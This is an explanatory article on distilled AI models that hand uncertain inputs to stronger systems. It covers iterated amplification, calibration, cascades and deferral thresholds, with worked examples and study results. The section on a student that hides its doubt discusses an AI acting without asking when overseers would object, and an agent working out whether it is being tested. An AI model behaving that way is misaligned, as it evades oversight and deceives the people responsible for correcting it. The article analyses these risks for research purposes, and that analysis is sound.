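# Distilled AI models that hand hard or high-stakes inputs back to a stronger system

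## Amplification, distillation and what it means for a model to know its limits

Distillation means training a fast, cheap model (the student) to reproduce the answers of a larger or slower system (the teacher). The student usually matches the teacher on most inputs and gets some of the rest wrong. One way to deal with these errors is deferral, in which the student answers the inputs it can handle and passes the others to a stronger system, often its teacher. Commercial services do this to save money. AI safety researchers came to the same idea through a training scheme called iterated amplification, where the teacher consists largely of calls to the student. In both settings, deferral helps only if something in the student's output separates its likely mistakes from its likely successes, which is roughly what people mean by a model knowing its limits.

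Distillation goes back to a 2015 paper by three Google researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton. Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper* (2025) explains that the teacher gives the student a probability for every possible answer, not just its top choice. For one picture, the student might receive 30% dog, 20% cat, 5% cow and 0.5% car, and learn that dogs look a lot like cats and hardly at all like cars. The probabilities also show how uncertain the teacher is. Students in iterated amplification usually train on finished answers, so they get no information about how close the teacher came to answering a particular question differently.

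### The loop

Iterated amplification is meant for tasks that nobody can demonstrate or grade directly, such as choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) first implemented it in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A person breaks a question that is too big for them into subquestions, copies of the model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The person and the copies make up the amplified system, which is slow but somewhat better than one copy working alone. The model then learns to predict the amplified system's answer directly from the question, without using subquestions. This makes the model a better assistant, so the next amplified system is better too, and the model then learns to predict that system's answers.

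Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, had already pointed out that the Go program AlphaGo Zero learns in much the same way. It picks each move with 1,600 steps of tree search guided by a neural network, and the network learns to predict the move that the search will pick. As the network improves, the search gets stronger, so the moves the network learns to predict also get better.

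Multiplication makes the steps easier to follow. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, use it as a toy case, which they did not build, for a network that can already add:

1. The network trains on the easiest products: single digits, such as 5 × 6 = 30, and multiplication by ten, such as 10 × 234 = 2340.
2. It trains on demonstrations of how to split a product into easier ones. For instance, 8 × 17 becomes 8 × 10 plus 8 × 7.
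3. In the amplification step, the network solves products slightly too hard for it to do outright, by splitting them and adding up the parts.
4. In the distillation step, it trains on the products it has just solved, until it can give each answer in a single call.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat on harder products.

To compute 384 × 19, the network can split it into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19. Early in training, it can't compute either product in a single call, so it has to split them into 300 × 10, 300 × 9, 80 × 19 and 4 × 19, and then split some of those. After a few rounds of distillation, it can compute 300 × 19 = 5700 and 84 × 19 = 1596 directly, and only has to add them to get 7296. After one more round, if the training works, it can compute 384 × 19 in a single call.

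The attraction of the scheme is that no one ever has to run the whole tree of splits, which can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. A question that splits in two at each of twenty levels has about a million pieces at the bottom.

Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five small algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a graph, using a hand-written program to split the questions in place of a person. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the true answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting program per task, compared with tens of millions of labelled examples for the other model. The experiments did not show whether people can split up messy real-world questions in this way.

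*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a related method. The researchers recorded a 480-billion-parameter model as it called itself on pieces of a task, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the recordings. The student needs less compute because it is smaller, but it still works through a tree of calls instead of answering in a single call.

### Why the student falls short

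In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the student was always less accurate than the amplified system it was imitating. The shortfall also travels upward, since an amplified answer needs several of the student's sub-answers to be right at once. If it needs four, and the student gets each one right 95% of the time independently, all four come out right only 81% of the time. (The loss per level in the actual experiments was slight.)

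Distillation cannot close all of the gap, even in principle. Evans and colleagues write that one cannot in general distil an exponential tree of calls into a single call. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, runs each input through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can perform before it produces a token. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that making the layers wider does little to raise this limit, because the width would probably have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the input.

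A model can get around the cap by writing out its reasoning, but it is then limited by the length of its context, the text it can attend to at once. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) proved in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* that a model that calls itself on subtasks, each in a separate context of about S tokens, can solve problems that take a number of steps exponential in S. A model that does all its work in one sequence would need an exponentially longer context to solve the same problems.

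Multiplication illustrates a different failure, in which a model could do the job in a single call, but ordinary training doesn't teach it how. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on products of two four-digit numbers, using only questions and answers. It got under 1% right, and a twelve-layer model did no better. The same two-layer network reached 100% when the training data initially included the written working, which the researchers gradually removed. The failed network had learned the digits at both ends of the product but never the middle ones, so its wrong answers would look plausible at a glance.

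*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency* (2026) argues that multiplication is not inherently hard and attributes the difficulty to writing numbers in a line. When the digits are laid out on a two-dimensional grid, a model with 321 parameters is enough. But that model repeatedly applies a small local step, which is closer to running the amplification tree than to replacing it with one call.

Imperfect distillation can still be useful. The network in AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, falls well short of perfect play at chess or Go, but it is very strong by human standards and even stronger when combined with search.

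The student's errors are also unevenly spread. Evans and colleagues expect them to be larger on inputs unlike the training data, and Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, found that errors can rise abruptly. They trained small transformers to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions, either in one long written trace or by recursive calls with separate contexts. Both methods were close to perfect up to the longest traces in training. On traces 1.25 to 1.5 times that length, the single-trace model's accuracy fell to 24.5%, while the recursive model's stayed at 99.3%. The drop came partly from shortcuts. In one test, the single-trace model had learned to copy an earlier number that happened to equal the answer throughout training, and it still copied that number in 92.7% of cases when the two no longer matched. The single-trace model wrote out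 its steps, so this does not directly test a distilled student, but it would be surprising if a student that skips those steps did better.

Repeating the loop can compound errors, because each round trains on the previous round's answers. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained models on their own answers to steadily longer arithmetic problems, without splitting the problems into smaller ones. The models progressed from adding 16-digit numbers to adding 100-digit numbers (with the digits in reverse order), even though nobody checked the answers. On multiplication, errors accumulated and the process failed until the researchers began filtering out suspect answers, for instance by majority vote.

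### Calibration and discrimination

Evans and colleagues suggest that the student fall back on the slow process when its own answer is likely to be wrong, provided the student is calibrated. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition, which is that a model is calibrated if a share *p* of the answers it gives with confidence *p* are correct. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right.

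The common measure of departure from this is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts *n* answers into groups of similar confidence (B₁, B₂ and so on), takes the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A calibration error of zero is perfect. Discrimination is a separate property that describes how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Ties count as half, chance is 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives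 1.

Suppose three students give the same ten answers, six right and four wrong, and differ only in the confidence they attach.

| Answer | Correct? | Student A | Student B | Student C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 60% | 80% | 99% |
| 2 | yes | 60% | 80% | 99% |
| 3 | yes | 60% | 80% | 99% |
| 4 | yes | 60% | 80% | 99% |
| 5 | no | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 6 | yes | 60% | 40% | 99% |
| 7 | yes | 60% | 40% | 99% |
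| 8 | no | 60% | 40% | 90% |
| 9 | no | 60% | 40% | 90% |
| 10 | no | 60% | 40% | 90% |
| **ECE** | | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |

Student A is perfectly calibrated because it reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time. But its confidence scores are useless for deferral, because a threshold above 60% would send back all ten answers and any lower threshold would send back none. Sending back half of them at random would, on average, leave the error rate on the rest unchanged at 40%.

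Student B is just as well calibrated, and its confidence gives some information about which answers are wrong. If it hands back every answer with confidence below 50%, it hands back five answers, including three of its four errors, and the error rate on the rest drops to 20%. Its AUROC is calculated by pairing each of its six right answers with each of its four wrong ones. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 of those 24 pairs, equal confidence in 10 and lower confidence in 2. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or 0.71.

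Student C is overconfident, giving 90% confidence to answers that are all wrong, but a deferral threshold of 95% still catches every error. Someone who took its confidence at face value and set the threshold at 85% would catch none. A deferral rule therefore needs discrimination to find the errors, while calibration helps in choosing the threshold and predicting how many errors will get past it.

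Student C's defect is easier to repair than Student A's. With some labelled examples, one can replace Student C's 99% and 90% with something close to 100% and 0%. Relabelling can't repair Student A's confidence. More generally, Grimbly (2026) notes in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* that any recalibration that keeps the order of the answers leaves AUROC unchanged. Grimbly tested seven open models on multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages. Their AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. To keep its error rate down to its English level, a model could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions, on average. Recalibration lowered the ECE but didn't change that share.

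### Abstaining, cascades and routers

A model abstains when it declines to answer, and no other system has to answer instead. This is usually called selective prediction. Its two measures are coverage, the share of inputs the model answers, and the error rate on those inputs. Student B with its threshold at 50% has a coverage of 50% and an error rate of 20%. Even the first implementation of iterated amplification had a crude form of abstention. Its splitting program returned a question mark whenever the sub-answers were inconsistent or inconclusive, and the student learned to predict these question marks as well as ordinary answers.

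Moslem and Kelleher (2026), in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, define a cascade as trying a smaller, faster model first and moving up to a larger one only when the first response looks inadequate. Both models therefore answer every input that moves up. A router avoids this by choosing a model based on the query, before any model has answered.

A router makes this saving at a disadvantage because, unlike a cascade, it cannot use the model's answer when deciding whether to hand a question over. Finlay and colleagues distinguish two easily confused kinds of confidence. Before a model starts work, its confidence can only estimate how often it would solve a question like this one. Afterwards, its confidence can also reflect the working and the particular answer. For example, a student who solves a certain kind of problem half the time can do no better than report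 50% confidence in advance, but after attempting one may find that the sum fails a check.

One system can both abstain and defer. In *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (2025), each model in a cascade has two confidence thresholds. If these are, say, 80% and 30%, the model returns its answer when its confidence is above 80%, passes the input to the next model when it is between the two, and abstains without passing the input on when it is below 30%. It abstains this early because small and large models often have low confidence on the same inputs, so the larger model would probably have abstained too.

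A distilled student that hands inputs back to its amplified system is the lower model in an unusual cascade. The cascades that Moslem and Kelleher survey pass inputs up to an independently trained model. But the amplified system sends its subquestions to copies of the student, so if the student gets one of them wrong, the same mistake can reappear in the amplified system's answer.

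## The case for letting the student hand inputs back

Evans and two colleagues turned their suggested fallback into a research proposal, "IDA, Fast and Slow" (IDA stands for iterated distillation and amplification). The fast process is a single call to the student, and the slow process is amplification with a limit of *n* calls. The algorithm runs the fast process on every problem, then decides whether to run the slow one too by weighing its greater accuracy against a stated penalty for time or computation. The researchers reported no results and weren't working on the project themselves. They published the outline to encourage others to take it up.

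Handing inputs back was appealing partly because it was efficient. People spend longer on problems that look hard, whereas a network inside a web application may have a fraction of a second for every input. Even AlphaZero, which had time to search during matches, spent a fixed proportion of its remaining time on each move, however difficult the position. IDA training produces both a fast process and a slow one, so using only one would be wasteful.

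### Deciding when to run the slow process

The outline gives two ways to make the decision, one of which is to train it end to end. Both processes run on every training problem, and the system learns from the results which problems justify the extra calls. If the reward for a right answer is ten times the penalty for running the slow process, the slow process is worth running only where it raises the chance of a right answer by more than ten percentage points.

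The other way is the confidence-based fallback, which runs the slow process whenever a calibrated student is unsure. This is simpler, but it doesn't account for how much the slow process would help. If the student has a 50% chance of being right and the amplified system has a 55% chance, the fallback will still run the slow process for a gain of only five percentage points.

Both methods need correct answers to learn from. Arithmetic provides them, which is one reason it makes a convenient test. But on the tasks iterated amplification is meant for, the best available answer is often the amplified system's own. A decision rule trained on those answers learns to predict where the student will differ from the amplified system, so a mistake they share counts as a success in training.

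Evans and colleagues wanted any such method compared with simpler ones, such as spending the same computation on every problem. They had some reason for caution, since Fojo and colleagues had reported that networks taking a fixed number of steps performed similarly to Alex Graves's earlier networks, which learned when to stop computing. Evans and colleagues were also unsure whether their own mathematics and programming tasks required a clever way of allocating computation.

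### What deferral depends on

For deferral to make a distilled student trustworthy, five things have to be true:

1. The student is good enough on the inputs it answers itself.
2. It recognises the inputs on which it isn't good enough.
3. The amplified system does better than the student on the inputs it receives.
4. The amplified system is available in time.
5. The student does hand the input over.

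Suppose a student would get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong by itself. It hands back 150 questions, including 70 of those 100, and the amplified system gets 20 of the 150 wrong. The student still gets 30 of the questions it keeps wrong, so the combined system makes 50 errors instead of 100.

The student made thirty of those errors in 850 answers, a rate of 3.5%. Whether that is good enough depends on the job. If it isn't, the student can hand back more questions, although a student that hands back nearly everything saves hardly any computation. People can also choose not to use the system for some jobs. In comments included in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), Christiano writes that iterated amplification is meant to prevent an AI from causing a catastrophe intentionally, and isn't really meant to prevent catastrophic mistakes. He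 adds that once an AI is well-intentioned, people can make it more competent or avoid using it where its failures would be catastrophic.

Suppose instead that the student can't recognise its errors and hands back 150 questions at random. These would include only about 15 of its 100 errors, leaving about 85. The questions would be easier, on average, than those handed back in the first example, so the amplified system might get only 6 wrong, but the total would still be about 91 errors. Deferral could even increase the number of errors. If the student handed back only questions it had answered correctly, all 100 of its errors would remain, and any mistakes by the amplified system would add to them.

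Deferral also reduces errors only if the amplified system does better than the student on the questions it receives. In the original example, the student would have got 70 of the 150 deferred questions wrong, so the amplified system has to get fewer than 70 wrong. A good average over the full 1,000 doesn't guarantee this, because the 150 are unusually hard and the copies of the student inside the amplified system may struggle with the same questions.

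Christiano's agenda includes a partial remedy called reliability amplification, in which several copies answer the same subquestion and the majority answer is used. If three copies are each right 80% of the time, independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But some inputs make every copy fail in the same way, so they all agree on a wrong answer. Security amplification is meant for these inputs. It breaks each one into pieces so simple that, with luck, none can trigger the failure. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* discusses both methods mainly as protection against harmful behaviour, but voting has the same limitation with ordinary mistakes.

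The amplified system's availability matters because something has to happen while the student waits for it. If the system can't be reached for a third of the 150 questions and the student's own answers have to stand, total errors rise from 50 to about 67. The harm may be smaller where the student can leave a question unanswered, and much greater where a delay is itself dangerous.

Finally, suppose the student can recognise all 70 of the errors it should hand back but gives five of them as confident answers. The total rises to 55 at most, a change that someone watching only the overall error rate could easily miss. The change would matter a great deal, though, if those five weren't a random selection.

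### Whether the student can ask while in use

Close followers of Christiano's agenda have been unsure whether it relies on deferral after training. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Zhu (2018) writes that every distilled agent learns to ask its overseer for clarification whenever it is uncertain what people would approve of. The overseer is a person with a team of AI assistants, which also ask for clarification when they are uncertain. Christiano endorsed the FAQ as a reasonable account of his views.

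In the discussion that followed, one reader asked whether the agent was supposed to ask its overseer while in use and, if so, whether asking was the main safety mechanism or a backup. If asking is only a backup, the agent should be safe even when nobody is there to answer, but if it is the main mechanism, the agent loses most of its protection when it loses contact with the overseer.

One reply was that an agent may have to act without its overseer, so the goal is an agent that tries to do the right thing given its uncertainty. Showing that things will turn out well also requires arguing that the agent is competent enough or the situation easy enough. Being able to query the overseer makes the problem easier. This seems sensible but leaves the original question partly open, because the argument about competence has to cover every situation where a query might go unanswered.

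An amplified system made entirely of model calls might reply in seconds or minutes, but one that includes a person will be far slower than the student. One participant in the discussion worried that human feedback might be so slow compared with AI thinking that developers would have to choose between falling behind their competitors and going ahead without enough feedback. Christiano hopes to limit the human's part to very small questions, or to remove it, but thinks this might not work.

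In 2016, Christiano set out a model of catastrophes in which a judge can label any course of events, real or made up, as catastrophic while the agent is in training. Once the agent is acting in the world, it has no time to consult the judge, and a single catastrophe counts as total failure.

So all the protection has to come from training before the agent is deployed. In the version Christiano describes, a second AI acts as an adversary and invents situations in which the agent might do something catastrophic. Whenever the adversary succeeds, the example goes into the agent's training data with a negative reward. The agent is deployed only after the adversary has failed a set number of times in a row. Christiano saw serious problems with this method and didn't expect it to work alone.

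This kind of preparation requires the adversary to find the dangerous situation in advance, while a deferring student only has to notice it when it arrives. But the deferring student needs something safe to do until the answer comes. A car that reaches a confusing junction at speed keeps moving while it asks for help, and braking might cause a crash. Christiano's model assumes that at least one policy never leads to a catastrophe. Designers of a deferring system have to make sure that waiting is such a policy, or that the student asks early enough for waiting to be safe.

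### When an agent gains by asking

A student with an overseer on call still needs a reason to use it. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies this through a game between an AI agent and a human overseer. At each step, the agent either acts or asks, while the overseer simultaneously either trusts the agent or checks on it. If the agent asks and the overseer checks, the overseer can replace the proposed action or shut the agent down. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead.

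In the main version, both players receive the same reward. They lose a large amount, λ, if an unsafe action goes ahead, and small amounts when the agent asks and when the overseer checks. Suppose the proposed action has a probability *p* of being unsafe, the overseer checks with probability *q*, and checking always leads to a safe action. Looking at one step by itself, asking then pays when

$$p\,q\,\lambda > c_{\text{ask}}$$

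where the right-hand side is the cost of asking. In the researchers' first experiment, λ was 50 and asking cost 0.1. With an overseer that always checks, the agent gains by asking as soon as the risk is above 0.2%.

But if the overseer never checks, *q* is zero, and asking is pointless no matter how great the danger. Checking is also pointless if the agent never asks. Both players can therefore get stuck doing nothing about the risk, because neither would gain by changing alone. Overman and Bayati prove that if any safe arrangements exist, one of them uses the least oversight, and neither player can reduce that oversight alone while staying safe. Their theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find this arrangement.

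In their experiments, training did produce safe arrangements. In the first, the researchers trained an agent to cross a small grid world efficiently, froze it, and then put lava in three places along the paths it had learned. The overseer could recognise lava but knew nothing about the goal, so its corrections were random safe moves. The two learned by trial and error when to ask and when to check. Unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and both ended up intervening at about 28% of steps. An overseer can evidently be useful without being better at the task, as long as it can recognise danger.

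The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant operates software tools on vague instructions. In one, the assistant had to give guests access to a smart lock without being sure who was on the guest list. Two copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters played the assistant and the human, each with its own additional training. On scenarios held out from training, the assistant asked the human at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, averaged over ten runs.

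These figures are impressive, but the setting was favourable. The researchers labelled the steps in advance as safe or risky, and training penalised harm whenever it occurred. In ordinary use, a distilled student may never get feedback that an answer was wrong. If training penalises only one unsafe action in a hundred because the rest go unnoticed, the expected penalty shrinks by a factor of 100. With the grid-world numbers, asking would then be worthwhile only when the risk was above 20%. Training could produce a student that asks far too rarely, even though the student isn't working against its overseers.

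### A student that hides its doubt

A student that has acquired aims of its own is more troubling. If it can tell that its overseer would reject an action, it has a reason to take it without asking. Deferral gives it that opportunity, because the overseer sees only what the student hands over. In The Oversight Game, the overseer likewise can't intervene when the agent acts without asking. Overman and Bayati designed it this way to isolate what makes an agent ask voluntarily. They assume the agent is broadly cooperative and leave hostile agents to other research.

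They do allow the players' interests to differ a little. Suppose each player's reward departs from a shared reward by at most κ per step. If the agent then gains by switching from asking to acting at some point, the human loses at most

$$\frac{4\kappa}{1-\gamma}$$

where γ, the discount factor, sets how much future rewards count. With γ at 0.99, this comes to 400κ. With an unsafe action costing 50, as in the grid world, a private interest of 0.125 per step is enough for the guarantee to permit a loss as large as one unsafe action. The actual loss could be much smaller, but the guarantee gets weak quickly.

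The agent in Zhu's FAQ has to explain its actions when questioned, but Zhu concedes that nothing guarantees its explanations match its actual reasoning. Zhu hopes that honesty will be the easiest way to earn reward if the overseer investigates some cases very thoroughly. Similarly, companies falsify their accounts less when audits are strict and frequent. The equivalent for a deferring student would be to send some randomly chosen inputs to the amplified system, regardless of the student's confidence.

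In the later discussion, Zhu raised a harder version of the worry: an agent might devote 99% of its thinking to behaving exactly as its overseers want and 1% to working out whether it is still being tested. Christiano answered that adversarial training, formal verification and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a network) always have to deal with this threat. He disagreed that only a complete understanding of the network could expose the hidden 1%.

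This is a reasonable defence of the wider agenda. If every way of overseeing an AI has to cope with deception, then deception isn't a special objection to this one. But deferral is more vulnerable to deception than the methods Christiano listed. Adversarial training can search for bad behaviour without the student's cooperation, and interpretability is at least an attempt to do so. A rule based on the student's confidence relies on the student to flag its own bad behaviour.

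Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of Christiano's agenda, doubts that training can reliably produce deference. He expects it to produce a model that mostly behaves as intended but goes wrong on odd inputs, and he thinks deference is unusually hard to preserve as a system becomes more intelligent. Christiano replied that retraining can fix ordinary failures on unfamiliar inputs. He worries about failures that disable the means of correction, and hopes to train models that stay well away from anything irreversible. For a student that defers, missing some handovers would then be tolerable, as long as none of them involved an irreversible action.

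## Deferring when the student's own confidence is low

The simplest deferral rule hands an input back whenever the student's confidence is below a fixed threshold. C. K. Chow worked out where to put such a threshold in a 1970 paper on pattern recognition. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs a fixed amount *d*. If an answer has a probability *e* of being wrong, giving it costs *e* on average, so the model should abstain when

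$$e > d$$

A calibrated model should abstain whenever its confidence is below 1 − *d*, where *d* is the cost of abstaining divided by the cost of a wrong answer. If a wrong answer costs a company $5 and abstaining costs 50 cents, *d* is 0.1 and the threshold is 90%.

When a student defers instead of abstaining, *d* includes both the cost of running the stronger system and that system's error rate. If running it counts as 0.05 of an error, and it gets 5% of its answers wrong, *d* is again 0.1. Chow's rule uses the same *d* for every input, although the stronger system will do better on some inputs than others. More elaborate rules use an estimate of how well it will do on each input.

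Chow's threshold is right only if the student's confidence matches its actual chance of answering correctly. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that current models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. A student with this pattern will tend to keep hard inputs it should hand back, and may hand back easy ones it could have answered.

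A model's confidence can be far higher than its accuracy. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra attempt 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis. On average it gave itself a 62% chance of resolving a conjecture, but it resolved only about 10%. Its AUROC was 0.71, so its confidence still helped show which attempts were more likely to succeed. A threshold from Chow's formula would have been badly misplaced here, but one chosen from results on similar problems might have been useful.

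### Risk and coverage

People often can't quantify the harm of an error, so they compare a range of thresholds. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) credits Chow and later researchers, including El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010, with formalising the trade-off between coverage and risk. Risk here means the error rate on the inputs the model answers.

Suppose the student from the earlier example, which would get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong by itself, reports only five levels of confidence, all perfectly calibrated. The last two columns show the result of setting the threshold at each level.

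| Confidence | Questions | Errors | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 500 | 5 | 50% | 1.0% |
| 95% | 200 | 10 | 70% | 2.1% |
| 90% | 150 | 15 | 85% | 3.5% |
| 65% | 100 | 35 | 95% | 6.8% |
| 30% | 50 | 35 | 100% | 10.0% |

The risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the curve would be flat at 10%, the student's overall error rate. If confidence ranked every right answer above every wrong one, risk would stay at zero up to 90% coverage.

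The averages in the last column can be misleading. When coverage rises from 85% to 95%, the student gets 35% of the extra 100 questions wrong, but the average risk only rises from 3.5% to 6.8%. Chow's rule compares *d* with the 35%. If *d* is 0.2, stopping at 85% coverage gives a total loss of 60, with 30 from errors and 30 from the 150 deferred questions. Stopping at either 70% or 95% would give a total loss of 75.

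This student's AUROC is 0.88, high compared with those in the experiments below. The student still makes five errors at 99% confidence, and no threshold can catch them without deferring every question.

### Where the confidence comes from

Token probabilities are the measure of confidence that takes the least extra computation, because a language model already computes a probability for every possible next token. A multiple-choice answer therefore comes with a probability for the chosen letter. For longer answers, one can average the token probabilities, but the average partly reflects the wording, because a model can give different probabilities to two phrasings of the same claim.

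Measuring a student's confidence from its token probabilities requires access to those probabilities, which some APIs don't provide. Burleigh noted in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (April 2026) that Anthropic's API did not expose them and that OpenAI disabled them for reasoning models. More recently, OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity have offered interfaces that return a probability for each option of a fixed multiple-choice question. Developers who train their own student have its weights, so they can compute the probabilities themselves.

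One can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage after its answer. This takes only a few extra tokens and works through any API, but the percentages can be unreliable. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 200 four-option questions to 15 commercial models. They scored each model by the average squared gap between its stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Five models scored worse than someone who guesses at random and always reports 25%.

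Smaller models scored worse than larger ones of the same generation, which matters because the student is usually the small model. Part of the difference is that the score also rewards accuracy, and small models get more questions wrong. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last. Nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%.

Another way to estimate confidence is to ask the student the same question several times and measure how often its answers agree. This needs no access to the model's internals, but ten samples cost roughly ten times as much as one, which can wipe out the savings from using a small student. Taking more samples may not help much. Grimbly found that in African languages, going from 10 samples to 40 raised the AUROC of three models by at most 0.024. Even the African-language answers with the highest agreement were wrong more often than the same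 models' English answers overall.

Finally, one can train a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict from the student's internal activations whether its answer is right. A probe adds little computation to each answer, but training it requires access to the student's weights and a set of labelled answers.

In *Confident or Seek Stronger*, Chuang, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared eight versions of these signals on 14 datasets, using small models with one to eight billion parameters. Probes and perplexity, a measure computed from token probabilities, were consistently the best at choosing which questions to send to a larger model, while stated confidence was consistently poor. Probes did well even when tested on one dataset after training only on the other 13, which suggests they can be useful without labelled examples of the task at hand.

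A probe seems a natural choice for a distilled student because its developers have the weights and can use the teacher's answers as labels. But a probe trained on those labels would miss any mistakes the student and teacher share.

### A cascade for marking maths explanations

Burleigh's study tested stated confidence in a practical setting. Khan Academy, an online education provider, uses a chatbot to question pupils about their maths answers, and a scoring system then judges whether each conversation meets certain criteria. Burleigh used 2,100 of these judgements, from 1,200 conversations about four high-school problems. Three experts independently made each judgement, and their majority view counted as correct.

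Three small models gave a verdict on each case, followed by their estimate of the probability that it was right. Three larger models from the same companies gave verdicts only. Because every model judged every case, Burleigh could calculate the results of deferring at any confidence threshold. For each pair of models, Burleigh looked for the cheapest threshold that kept agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, within 0.02 of the large model's. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, which matters here because the correct verdict was "not met" in 75% of cases. A model that always gave that verdict would be right 75% of the time but have a kappa of zero.

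| | Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AUROC of small model** | 0.857 | 0.757 | 0.678 |
| **Distinct confidence values** | 13 | 36 | 3 |
| **Threshold** | 77% | 80% | 99% |
| **Deferral rate** | 7% | 47% | 13% |
| **Kappa, small model alone** | 0.783 | 0.677 | 0.740 |
| **Kappa, cascade** | 0.802 | 0.763 | 0.783 |
| **Kappa, large model alone** | 0.819 | 0.770 | 0.810 |
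| **Cost saving over large model** | 76% | 49% | 81% |

The Claude cascade matched Opus to within the study's margin of error at 76% lower cost. This is a little less impressive than it sounds, because Haiku was already close to Opus and deferral closed only about half of the gap. But Haiku's confidence was a good indicator of which cases were difficult. Its kappa would have been 0.211 on the 139 cases it deferred, compared with 0.831 on the rest. Those 139 were also hard for Opus, which reached only 0.471 on them.

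GPT-5.4 nano's confidence was also informative but too low overall. It deferred nearly half its cases, which used up much of the possible saving.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which came last in *ConfidenceBench*, nearly always reported confidence close to 100%. Burleigh's highest threshold, 99%, deferred the 13% of cases where the model was slightly less confident. Those cases were harder, and deferring them raised kappa. Confidence barely varied among the remaining 87%, leaving almost no basis for choosing which of them to defer. The cascade stayed measurably worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro alone.

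Haiku's AUROC is much higher than the benchmark by Chuang and colleagues would suggest for stated confidence. Burleigh's models were newer and more capable, and the task was different, so stated confidence probably has to be tested separately for each student and task. Burleigh tried only one wording of the confidence question and used off-the-shelf models rather than a student trained on its partner's verdicts.

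### Thresholds with a guarantee

A threshold that did well on a few hundred labelled examples may just have been lucky. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, use a procedure called fixed-sequence testing to guard against this. Their models judge which of two texts people would prefer, but the procedure applies wherever labelled examples are available. The user chooses a maximum error rate, α, and an acceptable chance, δ, that the procedure will fail to deliver it. It then works as follows:

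1. Start with a very high threshold, such as 99.9%. Count the labelled examples with confidence at or above it (*n*) and the errors among them (*k*).
2. Calculate the highest true error rate *R* at which *k* or fewer errors would still occur with probability at least δ:

$$\hat{R}^{+} = \sup\{R : P(\mathrm{Bin}(n, R) \le k) \ge \delta\}$$

3. If this is no higher than α, lower the threshold slightly and repeat. At the first failure, stop and use the last threshold that passed.

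Suppose α is 5% and δ is 10%. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* answers would be 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 10% when *n* is 45. A threshold therefore passes if at least 45 examples clear it and the student answers all of them correctly. If the student makes one error, at least 77 examples must clear it.

Testing the thresholds in a fixed order keeps these numbers low. Trying 50 thresholds and then choosing one would give bad thresholds up to 50 chances to pass by luck, and the standard correction for this would raise the requirement from 45 flawless answers to 122. With a fixed order, the procedure can end on a bad threshold only if the first bad one it reaches passes the test, which has a probability of at most δ.

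In one experiment, Jung and colleagues ran a cascade from Mistral-7B through GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 on pairs of summaries. They calibrated each model on the examples that the models before it had passed on, and divided δ among the three. With a target of 90% agreement with people and δ at 10%, the cascade met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. When they gave GPT-4 the lowest threshold that looked good enough on the labelled examples, without the statistical test, it met the target in only 47.5% of splits. However, the guarantee reduced coverage, and the cascade left 44% of the pairs unjudged.

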